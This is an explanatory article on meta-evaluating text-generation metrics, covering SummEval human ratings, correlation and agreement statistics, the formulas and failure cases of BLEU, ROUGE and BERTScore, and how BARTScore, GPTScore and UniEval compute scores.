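# Language-model evaluators such as G-Eval and UniEval compared with word-overlap metrics for judging generated text

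## What is being judged, and how a metric is tested against people

Automatic evaluation of generated text means scoring a machine's writing with a program instead of a human reader. The oldest programs still in common use, BLEU (made for translation) and ROUGE (made for summaries), count the words that the machine's text shares with a human-written text. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, called embeddings, instead of the words themselves. Since about 2022, researchers have also used language models as evaluators. Some train a model to grade text, as with UniEval, and others give a general-purpose model written instructions, as with G-Eval. Researchers test all of these methods by comparing their scores with human ratings, a procedure called meta-evaluation.

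Automatic metrics are needed because systems produce too many summaries for people to rate. Much of the testing uses news summaries, and the standard collection is CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles with short human-written summaries. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) reports 11,490 articles in the CNN/DailyMail test portion, while the two sets of human ratings used in the paper cover 100 articles each. Running sixteen systems over the whole test portion would produce 183,840 summaries. A developer who changes a system every few days cannot pay people to read even one system's output each time.

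The *source* is the article being summarized, the *candidate* is the machine-written summary to be scored, and a *reference* is a human-written summary of the same article. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore need a reference to compare the candidate with, but a language model can often score a candidate without one, which is called *reference-free* evaluation.

### The SummEval ratings

Much of the evidence on summaries comes from one dataset, SummEval. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) built it by picking 100 articles at random from the CNN/DailyMail test set and collecting the summaries that 16 systems had written for them, 1,600 in all. The systems date from 2017 to 2019. Some are extractive, meaning that they copy sentences from the article, and others compose their own wording. Each article also has 11 reference summaries, the one published with it and ten more. Three experts and five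 crowd workers scored every system summary from 1 to 5 on four quality dimensions, for a total of 51,200 scores.

*Coherence* is how well the sentences fit together and build on one another. Several candidates describe a Queen's Guard soldier who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace while a tourist, David Meadwell, was filming. One of them opens with Meadwell and continues "he lost his footing", so that the tourist seems to have fallen. The experts gave it 2.7 for coherence. *Consistency* is factual agreement with the source. The same candidate says the entire incident was "caught on a manhole cover", and it scored 2.0 for consistency. *Fluency* is the quality of individual sentences in grammar, formatting and readability. The dimensions are scored separately because a candidate can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a candidate containing the words "caught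 on camera camera camera" got 1.7 for fluency but the full 5.0 for consistency.

*Relevance* is the selection of important content. The clearest fault here is in a reference, the published summary of a story about the footballer Radamel Falcao, which includes an invitation to click for more Manchester United news. The experts gave it 2.3 for relevance.

On average, the experts rated the published references 3.26 for coherence, compared with 4.18 for the best system. Fabbri and colleagues attribute this to how the collection was made. Many of its references are bullet points joined together, and some still contain links and teasers for other stories. Any metric that scores text by its similarity to such references is affected by their flaws. Reiter (2026) argues more generally in *NLG Evaluation* that comparing machine text with human text no longer makes sense as a test of quality once the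 machine text may be better.

The raters saw the source article and a group of five summaries in random order. Every group included the reference summary as a common point of comparison. The crowd workers came through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The experts had all written about summarisation, two for academic conferences and one in an undergraduate thesis. Fabbri and colleagues tested metrics against the experts' average ratings, which hardly correlate with the crowd workers' averages.

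The summaries are old for this field, but researchers still use the ratings. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, October 2026) used them to study 17 language models as judges.

### Correlation and agreement

A correlation coefficient measures how closely human scores and metric scores for the same texts rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no relation) to 1. Papers on evaluation use three such coefficients.

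Pearson's r measures how closely the points lie along a straight line. With x for the metric's scores, z for the human scores and a bar for an average,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(z − z̄) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(z − z̄)² ).

Pearson's r depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose people score five summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while the metric scores them 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The metric ranks the summaries exactly as people do, yet r is only 0.76. A single extreme case can also inflate r. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example in which one added outlier brings Pearson's coefficient to 0.99, with Kendall's at 0.82.

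Spearman's ρ is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores. If there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a text's two ranks and n is the number of texts. Kendall's τ is C − D divided by the number of possible pairs of texts, where C is the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order (concordant) and D is the number they put in opposite orders (discordant).

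Here are five summaries with their places in a human ranking and in a metric's ranking.

| Summary | Human rank | Metric rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Five summaries make ten pairs, and two of them, A with B and D with E, are in the wrong order, so Kendall's τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both figures are correct for the same rankings. A Spearman of 0.8 in one paper and a Kendall of 0.6 in another may therefore describe equally good metrics, and comparing the two numbers directly can mislead readers.

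None of the three coefficients measures whether the evaluator's scores match the experts' scores. An evaluator that scored every summary exactly one point lower than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them but never give the same score. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models as judges of medical text, therefore treats correlation (the same ordering) and agreement (the same labels) as separate findings.

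For agreement among raters the usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

With numerical scores, disagreement is the average squared difference. Observed disagreement compares scores that different raters gave the same text, while chance disagreement compares scores drawn from the whole pool, regardless of text. If one rater gives three summaries 1, 3 and 5 and another gives them 2, 3 and 5, observed disagreement is 1/3, chance disagreement is about 5.1, and alpha is 0.94. If the scores are instead 5, 5, 5 and 4, 5, 5, the raters still differ by one point on the first summary, but chance disagreement is also 1/3 because nearly every score is 5, and alpha falls to 0. A low alpha can therefore mean that the raters were careless or that the texts were too similar in quality for the scale to separate.

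In SummEval, the crowd workers reached an alpha of 0.49 and the experts, at first, only 0.41. The experts then reviewed the cases where two of their scores differed by more than two points, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that rise was to be expected, because they could see one another's scores while they revised. The overall figure also masks differences between dimensions. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, recomputed alpha from the released expert scores and got 0.55 for coherence and 0.40 for relevance.

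### Comparing summaries and comparing systems

A correlation on SummEval can show either how well a metric helps a person choose the best of several summaries of one article or how well it helps a developer decide which system is better overall.

Picture the scores as a grid with a row for each of the 16 systems and a column for each of the 100 articles. The experts' averages fill one grid and the metric's scores fill another. For the *summary-level correlation*, take the same column from both grids, correlate the 16 pairs of scores in it, repeat for every column, and average the 100 coefficients. For the *system-level correlation*, average along each row first, so that every system has one human score and one metric score, and then correlate those 16 pairs. With x and z as before, i for the system, j for the article and M for the number of articles:

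summary level = (1/M) Σⱼ corrᵢ(xᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)

system level = corrᵢ( (1/M) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ, (1/M) Σⱼ zᵢⱼ )

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) give both formulas in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*. They add that an average of correlations is not strictly a correlation, although the field treats it as one.

The two results can differ completely. In this invented example, people give system A 5 points, system B 4 and system C 3 on every article, and the metric's scores are as follows.

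| System | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The averages put the systems in the right order, so system-level Kendall's τ is 1. Within articles, the order is right for one and exactly reversed for the other two, so summary-level τ is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or −0.33. Subtracting every metric score from 10 flips both signs, giving 0.33 at summary level and −1 at system level.

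Real data are less extreme, but the same thing happens. Errors that vary randomly from article to article largely cancel when scores are averaged. If the errors are independent, the typical error in an average over 100 articles is a tenth of the error on one article. A metric that is little use on any one summary may therefore still rank systems well. Averaging does not remove errors that consistently raise or lower one system's scores. If a metric scores long summaries too high, a system that writes long summaries keeps its unearned lead however many articles are averaged.

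It is therefore risky to assume that an evaluator will rank systems correctly when its individual judgements are poor. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this assumption with five language models that compared chatbot answers. They preregistered the prediction that the models' system rankings would reach a median Kendall's τ of at least 0.8 with the human ranking, but the median was 0.67.

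System-level figures are also coarser than they look, because they rest on so few systems. Han and Kim had nine, which make 36 pairs, and the difference between a τ of 0.889 and one of 0.667 came down to four of those pairs. SummEval's 16 systems make 120 pairs, which is still not many, and Deutsch and colleagues found wide confidence intervals around metrics' correlations in 2021. Human rankings also vary with the data used. In *Better than Random* (2024), coherence rankings from three different subsets of SummEval had a τ of 0.85, 0.65 and 0.33 with the full ranking.

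System-level correlation also depends on which systems are compared. The experts' average coherence scores in SummEval run from 2.28 for the weakest system to 4.18 for the strongest, and ranking those two correctly is easy. Researchers mostly need to distinguish a new system from a slightly older one that is nearly as good. When Deutsch, Dror and Roth (the 2022 paper) kept only pairs of systems with similar metric scores, the correlations for the three metrics they tested were much lower than over all pairs. A system-level correlation computed on systems of widely varying quality is therefore probably an upper estimate of the correlation a developer will get.

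Besides grouping by article or by system, one can pool all 1,600 summaries and compute a single coefficient, or correlate across articles within each system and average the results. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, combined four such groupings with the three coefficients and ranked 32 metrics under each of the 12 combinations. On SummEval, no two combinations produced the same ranking, and the rankings differed most when the grouping changed. Gao, Hu and colleagues also complain that some papers never state which grouping they used.

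### Tied scores

When three experts each give a summary a whole-number score from 1 to 5, the average can take only 13 values, so 16 summaries of an article cannot all have different averages. Gao and colleagues report that the share of ties in the expert scores is 10% for coherence and 13% for relevance, but 53% for fluency and 67% for consistency, where most summaries score at or near the top of the scale.

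Kendall's τ has no obvious way to treat a tied pair, since the pair is neither concordant nor discordant. Go back to the five summaries above and suppose that people had rated A and B as equal, and D and E as equal. The metric's ranking is unchanged, but its two mistakes now fall on pairs about which people had no preference: C is 8, D is 0, and two pairs are tied in the human scores alone. Dividing by all ten pairs gives 0.8. Leaving the tied pairs out gives a perfect 1. The most common variant, τ-b, takes a middle course,

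τ-b = (C − D) / √( (C + D + Tₕ)(C + D + Tₘ) ),

where Tₕ counts pairs tied only in the human scores and Tₘ pairs tied only in the metric's. Here it gives 8/√80, or 0.89. The same output from the same metric thus earns anything from 0.8 to 1, depending on the formula.

This matters a good deal when comparing language models with older metrics, because the two kinds of score differ greatly in how finely they separate texts. A model that answers with a whole number often produces ties. In the translation data that Deutsch, Foster and Freitag examined, metrics that prompt a GPT model gave the same score to 47% to 70% of the pairs of translations of the same sentence, compared with at most 1.3% for two trained metrics with continuous scores.

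τ-b gives no credit for a correctly predicted tie. Their example has six texts with human scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric's scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, with one pair of the 15 wrong. Another's are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which separates four texts that people rated the same and so gets six pairs wrong. τ-b is 0.78 for the first metric and 0.77 for the second. The three authors propose counting instead the share of pairs that a metric either orders correctly or correctly ties, which gives 0.93 and 0.60. Since that count puts metrics with continuous scores at a disadvantage, they pair it with a procedure that turns small differences in score into ties.

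If every score in a group is the same, the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) ran into this in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, when GPT-4 gave full marks for consistency to all 100 summaries from one system. Researchers commonly drop such groups from the average, so a metric can raise its average by giving tied scores. When Deutsch, Foster and Freitag sorted one translation metric's scores into a handful of bins, its average correlation rose sharply because many of the hardest groups now had identical scores and were dropped.

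### What a coefficient means for a single choice

When there are no ties, the share of pairs that a metric puts in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's coefficient. Someone who keeps the higher-scoring of two summaries of the same article will therefore keep the one that people rated higher 60% of the time at a summary-level τ of 0.2, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.5 the rate is 75%. A Pearson or Spearman coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to a lower rate, about two right choices in three if the scores follow a bell curve. These rates are averages over easy and hard pairs, and a metric will usually do worse when two summaries are close in quality, which is when help is most welcome. The coefficient also doesn't show where the mistakes will fall. Cong and colleagues found little overlap between the SummEval cases on which human ratings are erratic and those on which language models'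 ratings are. A τ of 0.2 is thus of little use for picking a single summary, but it may still help a developer who can average over thousands of articles, provided the errors do not all favour the same system.

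## How BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore compute a score, and what their formulas leave out

BLEU and ROUGE both count the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that the candidate shares with the reference. "The bank raised" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams and one 3-gram. BLEU relies on *precision*, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. ROUGE originally relied on *recall*, the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate.

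### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002. Plain precision is easy to cheat, and they gave an extreme example. The candidate is the word "the" seven times over, and one reference is "the cat is on the mat". Every word of the candidate occurs in the reference, so its precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore *clips* the count, giving an n-gram credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, and precision falls to 2/7. For n-grams of length n,

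pₙ = Σ min(count in candidate, count in reference) / number of n-grams in candidate,

where the sum runs over the different n-grams in the candidate. If there are several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.

BLEU-4, the usual version, takes the geometric mean of p₁ to p₄ (the fourth root of their product). Single-word matches mostly show whether the content is there, while matches on longer n-grams depend on word order and phrasing.

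A very short candidate can still have perfect precision. Suppose the reference is "the bank raised interest rates on Monday" and the candidate is "interest rates on Monday". All four precisions are 1, although the candidate omits the bank and what it did. BLEU corrects for this with a brevity penalty. With c for the candidate's length and r for the reference's,

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

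BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

The short candidate has four words against seven, so its penalty is e^(−0.75), and its BLEU is 0.47.

The false candidate "the bank cut interest rates on Monday" is as long as the reference, so it gets no brevity penalty. It shares six of seven single words with the reference, four of six 2-grams, two of five 3-grams and one of four 4-grams, so its BLEU score is (6/7 · 4/6 · 2/5 · 1/4)^(1/4), or about 0.49. The true sentence "the bank lifted interest rates on Monday" gets the same score, because neither "lifted" nor "cut" appears in the reference. The score also depends on the position of the changed word. "The bank raised interest rates on Tuesday" is also false, but it scores 0.81 because changing the last word removes only one matching n-gram of each length.

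BLEU multiplies the precisions, so a candidate with no matching 4-gram gets zero, however many single words match. Papineni and colleagues meant the metric for whole test sets, so they added up matches and totals over all sentences before dividing. Over thousands of sentences, some 4-grams nearly always match. People who use BLEU on single sentences usually smooth it by replacing the zeros with small positive values.

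### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 as a software package. ROUGE-N uses the same clipped matches as BLEU but divides them by the number of n-grams in the reference:

ROUGE-N recall = Σ min(count in candidate, count in reference) / number of n-grams in reference.

Extra words never lower recall, so a long candidate has an advantage. Many papers therefore report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

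ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. Recall is the length of that series divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the candidate. "The bank cut interest rates on Monday" shares the six-word series "the bank interest rates on Monday" with the seven-word reference, so its recall is 6/7.

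The table compares five candidates with "the bank raised interest rates on Monday". The ROUGE figures are recall, and BLEU is unsmoothed.

| Candidate | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the bank cut interest rates on Monday | no | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| the bank raised interest rates on Tuesday | no | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| the bank lifted interest rates on Monday | yes | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
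| on Monday the bank raised interest rates | yes | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| borrowing costs went up at the start of the week | yes | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

The false sentence about Tuesday has the highest BLEU score of the five. Moving "on Monday" to the front of the sentence lowers the ROUGE-L score more than reversing the sentence's meaning does. Everything in the last candidate is true, though it doesn't mention the bank, and the only word it shares with the reference is "the".

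Two other overlap metrics, METEOR and chrF, give credit for some inexact matches. METEOR matches single words but also accepts shared stems, synonyms and listed paraphrases, so it needs a stemmer and word lists for each language. chrF compares runs of characters instead of words, which gives partial credit to related forms such as "raise" and "raised".

### BERTScore

BERT is a language model that converts each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. These vectors are called contextual embeddings because they depend on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" gets one vector next to "river" and another next to "interest rates". The model is typically trained to predict hidden words from their surroundings, which tends to give similar vectors to words used in similar ways.

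Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced the exact match with a degree of similarity between these vectors. The program first runs the model on the reference and the candidate. It then computes the cosine similarity of every reference token with every candidate token, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For recall, each reference token takes the highest similarity it has with any candidate token, and the program averages these values. For precision, each candidate token does the same with the reference. With xᵢ for the reference tokens, yⱼ for the candidate tokens, and m and k for their numbers,

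recall = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision = (1/k) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

and the score that Zhang and colleagues recommend is the F1 of the two. Here is a small case with invented similarities, for the reference "rates rose" and the candidate "costs climbed quickly".

| | costs | climbed | quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| rates | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| rose | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The highest values in the rows are 0.7 and 0.9, so recall is their average, 0.8. The highest values in the columns are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4, so precision is their average, 0.67, and F1 is 0.73. BLEU and ROUGE would both give this candidate a score of zero.

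BERTScore matches greedily, pairing each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if several tokens share the same match. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, also use contextual embeddings but compare them with earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one text's set of vectors into the other's. Zhang and colleagues tried this distance on translations and found no consistent improvement over greedy matching.

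In practice, raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so they are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. For one English-to-German translation system, this turned an F1 of 0.867 into 0.656. Rescaling does not change which system ranks higher. An optional setting gives rare words more weight than common ones, but on translation it helped only sometimes and only a little.

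### What embeddings repair

BERTScore mainly improves on BLEU by recognising different wordings of the same thing. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations by similarity to their references, with separate rankings for human scores, BERTScore and sentence-level BLEU. They then picked out translation-reference pairs on which the rankings disagreed.

| Reference wording | Candidate wording | Human rank | BERTScore rank | BLEU rank |
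|---|---|---|---|---|
| opinion in Hungary | Hungarian view | 23 | 96 | 465 |
| to cut up to 30,000 jobs | will reduce jobs up to 30.000 | 119 | 39 | 441 |
| On Monday night | in the night of Tuesday | 413 | 135 | 55 |
| the German language | English | 558 | 131 | 313 |
| about 5ft 11in tall | about 1,80 metres in size | 124 | 551 | 528 |
| Wage gains have shown signs of picking up | Increases of wages showed signs of a recovery | 140 | 464 | 514 |

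BERTScore is much closer than BLEU to the human ranking in the first two pairs. Each of the next two translations contains a factual error, but BERTScore still ranks it in the top quarter. The last two translations are adequate, but both metrics rank them near the bottom. These are hand-picked extremes, so they show kinds of success and failure but not how often each occurs.

BERTScore's weakness with facts probably has the same cause as its strength with synonyms. "Monday" and "Tuesday" appear in almost the same contexts, as do "raised" and "cut", so a model that learns from context will tend to give them similar vectors. Averaging over all the tokens then dilutes any remaining difference. If one reference token in a text of N tokens has a best similarity of s, and all the others match perfectly, recall is 1 − (1 − s)/N. With N = 50 and s = 0.7, recall is 0.994. Even a completely unrelated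 word, with s = 0, would only reduce it to 0.98. A wrong word also slightly changes the vectors of its neighbours, so the actual loss can be larger, but nothing in the formula ensures that a reversed fact lowers the score more than an unusual synonym does.

BERTScore is only partly sensitive to word order. Its greedy matching ignores order, so it can tell "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" apart only through the context captured in its embeddings. Zhang and colleagues used sentence pairs of this kind to test how well each metric separates real paraphrases from pairs that only share their words. They measured the chance that a real paraphrase scores higher than a false one, which is 0.5 for a guess. On ordinary question pairs, BLEU reached 0.71 and BERTScore 0.76. On the scrambled pairs, BLEU fell to 0.53 and BERTScore to 0.69.

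### Limits that follow from the formulas

None of these formulas uses the source text. Suppose an article reports a rise of a quarter point, and the reference is still "the bank raised interest rates on Monday". One candidate adds "by a quarter point" and another adds "by a full point". Both have 11 words, of which seven match, so both have a ROUGE-1 precision of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.78. The invented figure lowers the score as much as the correct one, and a candidate that gave no figure would score higher than either. BERTScore may give the two slightly different scores, but the difference can't depend on the article.

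The reference has to stand for every good summary of the article, but people summarise the same article in very different ways. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) took three collections with several human summaries per document and scored each human summary against the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average ROUGE-L was 28.5 on SummEval, 27.5 on GUMSum, which covers 12 genres, and 24.9 on DUC2004, a set of very short news summaries. If ROUGE-L measured quality, these scores would suggest that most of the human summaries were poor. Scores also varied widely among summaries of the same document. On SummEval, the highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries of an article differed by about 35 points of ROUGE-1 on average, while the machine summaries spanned less than 20. Casola and colleagues advise caution with that comparison because the human and machine summaries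 were scored against different sets of references.

The choice of reference can change how BLEU and ROUGE rank systems, even over many articles. Casola and colleagues drew one reference at random for each SummEval article, ranked 20 systems by their scores, and repeated this 100 times. For BLEU and ROUGE, the agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, ranged from very weak to moderate, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. METEOR and BERTScore gave steadier rankings. When ROUGE took the best match among several references, it needed five to ten per article to become as stable as BERTScore was with one, but most summarisation datasets have only one. BERTScore's rankings were unstable on GUMSum, although with only four systems there, a single swap changes τ a great deal.

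Scoring by similarity to a reference also puts a candidate at a disadvantage when it is better than the reference. A candidate gets full marks for repeating the reference, and every departure lowers the score, even one that removes a fault. For example, SummEval's Falcao reference contains an invitation to click, and a candidate that sensibly left it out would have less overlap than one that copied it.

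This situation is common with current systems. Casola and colleagues had three master's students in computational linguistics rate summaries of 48 GUMSum documents without knowing who or what had written them. Claude 3.5's summaries averaged 4.75 out of 5 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance, compared with 4.54 and 4.22 for the human summaries. The margins are small, and GPT-4o's summaries scored lower than the human ones for coherence, at 4.42. But if machine and human summaries are about equally good, a candidate differs from any one human summary mostly in style and in what it includes.

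Reference-based metrics also reduce a text to a single number, or at most to a precision and a recall, and none of these measures a specific quality that people rate, such as coherence or fluency. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced UniEval, gives an example about the footballer Harry Kane. The candidate text says that Kane is up for two player awards, that "the Spurs striker has been released from the awards ceremony on Sunday", and that he "features in a new animation". The reference describes his form, his 30 goals for the season and his England debut. The candidate scores 0.44 on ROUGE-1 and 0.24 on BERTScore. Experts' ratings of it, converted to a 0-to-1 scale, were 0.00 for coherence, 0.25 for consistency, 0.33 for relevance and 1.00 for fluency.

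No single score could match both the 0.00 and the 1.00. The eleven words that the two texts share also show why overlap is so uninformative here. Six are function words ("has", "been", "in", "for", "the" and "and"), and the others are "Harry", "Kane", "Tottenham", "Spurs" and "season". They show that both texts are about the same footballer, but almost any summary of the article would contain them, whether or not its sentences were true or followed from one another.

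### Cost, repeatability and software

Despite these limits, the metrics are practical, partly because they run quickly. Zhang and colleagues scored a test set of 2,998 translated sentences in 5.4 seconds with a common BLEU program and in 15.6 seconds with BERTScore on a single graphics card that was ordinary for 2019. At that speed, BERTScore would score sixteen systems' summaries of the whole CNN/DailyMail test set in about a quarter of an hour, or somewhat longer because summaries have more than one sentence. The word-counting metrics don't need a graphics card, and they adapt to new languages fairly easily.

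These metrics are also repeatable, since the same texts, program and settings give the same score every time. Anyone can trace a BLEU or ROUGE score by listing the matching words, as with the Kane summary. BERTScore is only partly open to inspection, because a user can see which token matched which, but not why the model put their vectors close together. These qualities make overlap metrics useful for routine checks, such as detecting when a code change has broken a system's output. On some tasks, the metrics also agree quite well with people's judgments.

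However, scores are repeatable only if researchers use the same software, and with ROUGE they often don't. Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023) reviewed more than two thousand papers that used the metric. Most omitted settings needed to reproduce their scores, and many used unofficial packages whose defects made the scores wrong.

A program's settings affect the score even when the program has no defects. Some programs reduce words to their stems before counting, so that "raises" matches "raised". Against the reference used above, "the bank raises interest rates on Monday" has a ROUGE-1 recall of 7/7 with stemming and 6/7 without it. Some programs can also drop common words such as "the" and "on", which lowers the score of the false sentence about a cut from 6/7 to 4/5, and that of the true one about borrowing costs from 1/7 to zero. Many of the improvements that papers report are no larger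 than these differences. The differences do limited harm within a paper that uses one program throughout, but they can make a comparison between two papers meaningless.

The Kane summary and the reference printed beside it have 35 words each, counting "21-year-old" as three, and they share 11, which gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.31. Zhong and colleagues report 0.44, possibly because they used different settings or another of SummEval's references for the article.

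BLEU scores also depend on tokenisation, the step that splits text into words and punctuation marks, so developers now commonly use SacreBLEU, a program that standardises this step. BERTScore depends on the language model and on which of its layers supplies the vectors, so scores from different models are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models and recommend a different layer for most of them, such as the 17th of 24 in the large RoBERTa model they prefer for English.

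## How UniEval, G-Eval and related evaluators compute a score

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the program picks one. An evaluator can use these probabilities directly or have the model write out a judgment. Either way, the model can use the source article, which BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore do not use, and many of these evaluators need no reference text.

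### BARTScore and GPTScore: how probable is the text?

A model that has learned to write good summaries should give good summaries a higher probability than bad ones. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, turned this idea into a metric with BART, a model that reads one text and writes another. The program doesn't let BART write freely. It feeds in a finished text token by token and records the probability that BART gives each token. With x for the text that BART reads and y₁ to yₘ for the tokens of the finished text,

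BARTScore = (1/m) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x).

A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and scores closer to 0 are better. Dividing by m keeps long texts from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. The misleading Harry Kane summary scored −5.45 when BART read the reference. If the logarithms are natural, its tokens had a typical probability of about 0.4%. The score shows only whether the summary did better or worse than another, not whether it is good.

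BARTScore has several versions, which differ in the text BART takes as input and the text it scores. Scoring the candidate with the article as input mainly reflects faithfulness, though Yuan and colleagues also use it for coherence and fluency. Scoring the candidate with the reference as input gives a kind of precision, and scoring the reference with the candidate as input gives recall. The average of the two serves as an F score.

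The version that takes the article as input can penalise a false statement. In an invented example, the article reports a rise in interest rates and the candidate has seven tokens, six of which have a probability of 0.5. If the seventh is "raised", with a probability of 0.4, the score is −0.73. If it is "cut", with a probability of 0.05, the score falls to −1.02. But "lifted" is also true, and if BART gives that less usual word a probability of 0.04, the score is −1.05, slightly worse than for the false word. The score doesn't show whether a token is improbable because of what it states or because of how it is worded.

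Yuan and colleagues used no human ratings to build the metric. They tried to bring BART's task closer to summarising by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on CNN/DailyMail summaries and by putting phrases such as "in short" before the candidate. In the version that takes the article as input, they averaged the scores from 70 such phrases.

BARTScore still gives the same number for coherence as for fluency. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, addressed this by adding an instruction to the text that the model reads:

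GPTScore = Σₜ wₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, T(d, a, S)).

Here d describes the task, a defines the quality dimension, S is the source or the reference, and T is the template that combines them. The weights wₜ are all equal. For fluency, the template contains an instruction to generate "a fluent and grammatical summary" of the article, and the program scores the candidate as if it were the model's reply. Changing the instruction changes the probabilities, so each dimension gets its own score. Fu and colleagues wrote definitions for 22 dimensions and tried 19 models with 80 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). None of the models needed training as an evaluator.

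However, the model is still only continuing a text. The word "fluent" in the instruction shifts the probabilities somewhat, but nothing in the formula ensures the shift matches what people mean by fluency.

### UniEval: a yes/no question for each dimension

Zhong and colleagues put the question of quality to the model directly. To score coherence, UniEval reads the question "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", followed by the candidate and the article. The score uses the probabilities of just two possible answers:

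score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" has 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 spread over other words, the score is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 0.8. The same model scores each dimension using a different question. The model, T5-large, has roughly 770 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

UniEval's input depends on the dimension it is scoring. It takes the candidate summary and the source article for coherence and consistency, only the candidate for fluency, and the candidate and a reference summary for relevance. Its relevance score therefore depends, like a ROUGE score, on what one person chose to include in the reference.

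For fluency and consistency, the program scores each sentence separately and averages the results, so a single serious error lowers the score less in a longer summary. If a summary has two true sentences that score 0.95 each and a false one that scores 0.05, its consistency score is 0.65. With nine true sentences and one false one, it would be 0.86.

Zhong and colleagues had no large collection of rated summaries for training UniEval, so they made their own training data. They used reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail as good examples and damaged them in a different way for each dimension to create bad ones.

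| Dimension | How a good summary becomes a bad one |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Replace one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary |
| Consistency | Swap in an antonym, another number or another name, or cut part of a sentence |
| Fluency | Repeat, delete or shuffle a short run of words |
| Relevance | Replace several sentences with sentences from similar summaries |

Each dimension has 30,000 examples, half of them intact and half damaged. The correct answer is "Yes" for the intact examples and "No" for the damaged ones. One damaged text for fluency begins "Jack Bowlby's body discovered at Cheltenham College at Cheltenham College."

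The labels are easy to produce but not always right. Zhong and colleagues point out that deleting an unimportant phrase may leave a fluent sentence that the training data still labels as disfluent. UniEval's training also uses all the published references as examples of coherent text, although SummEval's experts gave such references mediocre scores for coherence.

Before any of this, the model went through an intermediate stage with 185,523 yes/no questions from related tasks.

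| Task | Examples | What the model must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 85,801 | Does one text follow from another, or mean the same? |
| Opening sentences | 60,000 | Is this the first sentence of this news article? |
| Grammar | 9,594 | Is this sentence acceptable English? |
| General questions | 30,128 | Is the answer to this question yes, given some background text? |

Zhong and colleagues then trained the model on coherence, fluency, consistency and relevance, in that order. Training on all four at once had made it worse at judging coherence. But a model trained on one dimension after another can lose earlier skills as it learns new ones, so they mixed in 20% of the earlier examples each time they added a dimension, a technique called replay. For relevance, the model trained on 30,000 new examples and 18,000 old ones. Training took five hours in total on two graphics cards.

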